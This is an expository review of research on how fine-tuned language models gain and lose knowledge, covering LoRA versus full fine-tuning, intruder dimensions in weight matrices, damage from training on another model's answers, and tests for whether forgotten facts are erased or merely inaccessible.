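Broad tests don't show why a model keeps one fact and loses another. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, followed individual facts through training. The facts were codes that two biomedical catalogues assign to terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 codes from one catalogue. In a separate run, they trained it on 400 codes from the other catalogue and withheld another 400.

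Before training, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each term and counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. In the first catalogue, the model learned latent codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the data and the other codes after 11.4. By the twentieth pass, it had learned 98.4% of the latent codes and 69.7% of the rest.

The model also improved on half-known facts without being trained on them directly. Of the 379 withheld codes that it had initially got wrong, it got 22 right at some point, and latent codes became right at almost 14 times the rate of the others. This may have little to do with the content of the training data. If the right code is already among the model's likelier answers, almost any change to the weights might make it the top answer. A model trained on unrelated text would be a useful control.

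The model lost facts too. It initially knew 43 codes from the second catalogue, but it got 24 of them wrong after at least one of the 20 passes. Some of these losses may have been temporary. Including a code in the training data cut its risk of loss by about 90%. Latent knowledge had no clear effect, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi conclude that it doesn't protect facts.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. With only 43 facts, the confidence interval for the effect of latent knowledge runs from an 84% lower risk of loss to a risk nearly five times as high. A code that the model gives as its first choice will usually also appear in 50 samples, so there were probably few known codes without latent knowledge to compare. The result does show that a model can answer correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards.

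### Whether LoRA forgets less

These losses happened with LoRA, so freezing the original weights doesn't preserve a fact while the adapter is on. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that plain LoRA substantially reduced performance outside the training subject. Penalizing changes to the most sensitive weights recovered about 4 percentage points. LoRA may still cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

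In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on coding questions, the average was 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. LoRA at that rank also learned less, solving 41.7% of the programming problems after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

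Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) challenge the general claim in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. They point out that Biderman and colleagues tested each method only at the learning rate where it learned best. At lower rates, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less. When Liu and colleagues compared the methods across a range of rates, for every LoRA model they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning did best when it used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining.

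Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2-small, a very small model. The one experiment on Llama-2-7B used the same mathematics data on which Biderman and colleagues had found full fine-tuning preferable to LoRA. LoRA may therefore still have an advantage for code in larger models.

The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets when it is trained with LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six kinds of adapter, and plain LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, LoRA had a high learning rate and caused the most forgetting.

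*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links forgetting to the length of pretraining. Longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to later changes, so it learns new things and loses old ones more easily. This might be another reason models with more pretraining lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster in Ji and colleagues' experiments on elasticity.

### Intruder dimensions

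LoRA also leaves a mark on the weight matrices that full fine-tuning doesn't. The mark shows up when one writes a matrix W as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along one direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ, and outputs the result along one direction u. The directions are the matrix's singular vectors, and the strengths are its singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. The u's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's.

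*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares these directions before and after training. It defines an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. It looks mainly at the ten strongest directions in each matrix, because a new direction among these can have a large effect on the output.

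An intruder can still be a mixture of old directions. An equal mixture of 4,096 of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 (about 0.016) with each one. If LoRA adds a strong enough term along such a mixture, that mixture becomes one of the matrix's leading directions.

In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared with LoRA at ranks up to 256, but almost never with full fine-tuning. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In one mathematics model, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. At least a third of the forgetting in that model therefore came from the adapter's interference, most of which was unnecessary for the new task.

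LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, but it forgot more at high learning rates. It also did worse when RoBERTa, an older language model, learned six tasks in a row. The researchers merged each adapter into the weights before training the next, and the intruders accumulated.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the reverse for a sequence of tasks in BERT, a similar model. Forgetting averaged 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But LoRA's final accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so it must have learned the tasks less well initially.

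Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict that an intruder will appear when a new direction exceeds a certain strength, which they calculate from the original matrix's singular values. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over several hundred directions, and in their tests its strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA concentrates its changes in a few directions and often exceeds the threshold. With the same rank-256 recipe, however, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B.

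The formula's predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices. Using one typical value for every matrix in an adapter did just as well, but finding that value requires a trained adapter. The formula also ranked matrices by their thresholds fairly well, which a single value can't do.

To show that the location of a change matters as well as its size, Xie and Alanwar strengthened only some of the Mistral adapter's matrices and measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Strengthening the matrices above their thresholds raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.9 to 9,340, while an equally large change to the others raised it only to 39. In Qwen and Llama, the damage from the two changes differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

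Xie and Alanwar avoided most of the damage to Mistral simply by halving the learning rate. Fine-tuning then raised perplexity only a quarter as much, and accuracy on school mathematics went from 64.6% to 68.8%. The original settings had evidently changed the model more than the task required.

### Learning from another model's answers

The source of the training answers can matter as well. In experiments from May 2026, researchers used LoRA to train models on another model's answers to everyday chat questions. The trained models mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge, but some became much worse at mathematics, particularly at harder problems that need long reasoning. This happened even to Qwen models trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger models.

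Imitating a weaker model therefore doesn't fully explain the damage. The researchers also tested whether the damage came from training on text that the model would have been unlikely to write, but the text's probability only weakly predicted the damage. Training on another model's lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than training on its chat answers, although the lists were even less probable.

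A third possibility was that training had added noise to the weights. To test it, the researchers marked the other model's answers as "mode B" and mixed them with an equal number of examples marked "mode A". After training, the models were worse at mathematics only when the prompt specified mode B. Noise in the weights would have hurt performance in both modes.

The researchers tentatively favour a fourth explanation, that the models had switched to an unfamiliar style and reasoned badly in it. Qwen usually writes mathematics with LaTeX and other formatting, but it stopped after learning from a small Llama model that rarely does so. Its results improved quickly when its answers started with some of the original Qwen's text. Models with a separate reasoning mode also kept their ability when the training covered only final answers.

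A small amount of further training on everyday chat answers that the model had written before the damage usually restored its performance in mathematics. This is the best evidence that most of the ability survived, because everyday chat can't teach competition mathematics. The memorised novels had survived instruction tuning in a similar way.

Recovery wasn't always complete. After full fine-tuning, Qwen regained all its performance, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters remained somewhat impaired. In another test, a damaged Qwen model given up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem came closer to the original's performance but didn't match it. Reinforcement learning helped some models and not others. The remaining gaps may be real losses, or the right training may just need longer to close them.

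### Erased or out of reach

A wrong answer after fine-tuning can mean that the weights no longer contain the information, or that they still contain it but the model doesn't use it. A good first test is to ask the question in other ways, especially since some forgetting seems to happen because the model misidentifies the task.

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, prompted models with only a list of examples and no question. A model that has learned Einstein's year of birth, for instance, should continue "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" with 1879. Four open models produced 61% of the tested facts this way, compared with 45% when the same weights were prompted in ordinary language. So for at least 16% of the facts, the models had the knowledge but answered the ordinary prompt wrongly.

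Even with these lists, Wu and colleagues extracted fewer facts from instruction-tuned models than from their base versions. The tuned models may have lost some of those facts. But instruction tuning may also have made them worse at continuing bare lists, which look much more like pretraining text than like a chat.

Repeated sampling can find answers that are no longer the model's first choice, but it often misses rare ones. If the correct answer still has a probability of 1%, there is a 61% chance that it won't appear in 50 samples. An answer that never appears in 50 samples could still have a probability of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

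Probes need many examples of the same kind, so they can test whether a model still separates true statements from false ones, but not easily whether it retains a particular code. A probe may fail even though the activations still carry the information in a form it can't detect, and the later layers may be unable to use information that a probe does detect.

Comparing relearning with a control can reveal traces that no prompt brings out, although a contrary habit can hide them.

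A single success with any of these methods, against a proper control, shows that something survived. A failure is evidence of erasure but not proof, because it covers only the prompts, layers and training settings that researchers tried. The evidence is stronger when methods with different weaknesses all fail. Luo and colleagues' bilingual model is the clearest example, because its activations and its slow relearning both pointed to a loss of French.

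The same approach could test whether fine-tuning overwrote the 24 biomedical codes. Researchers could sample the fine-tuned model many times for each code, with varied prompts. They could then retrain the model on the lost codes and on equally common ones that it had never learned. If the lost codes never appeared in the samples and took as long to learn as the others, fine-tuning had probably overwritten them.
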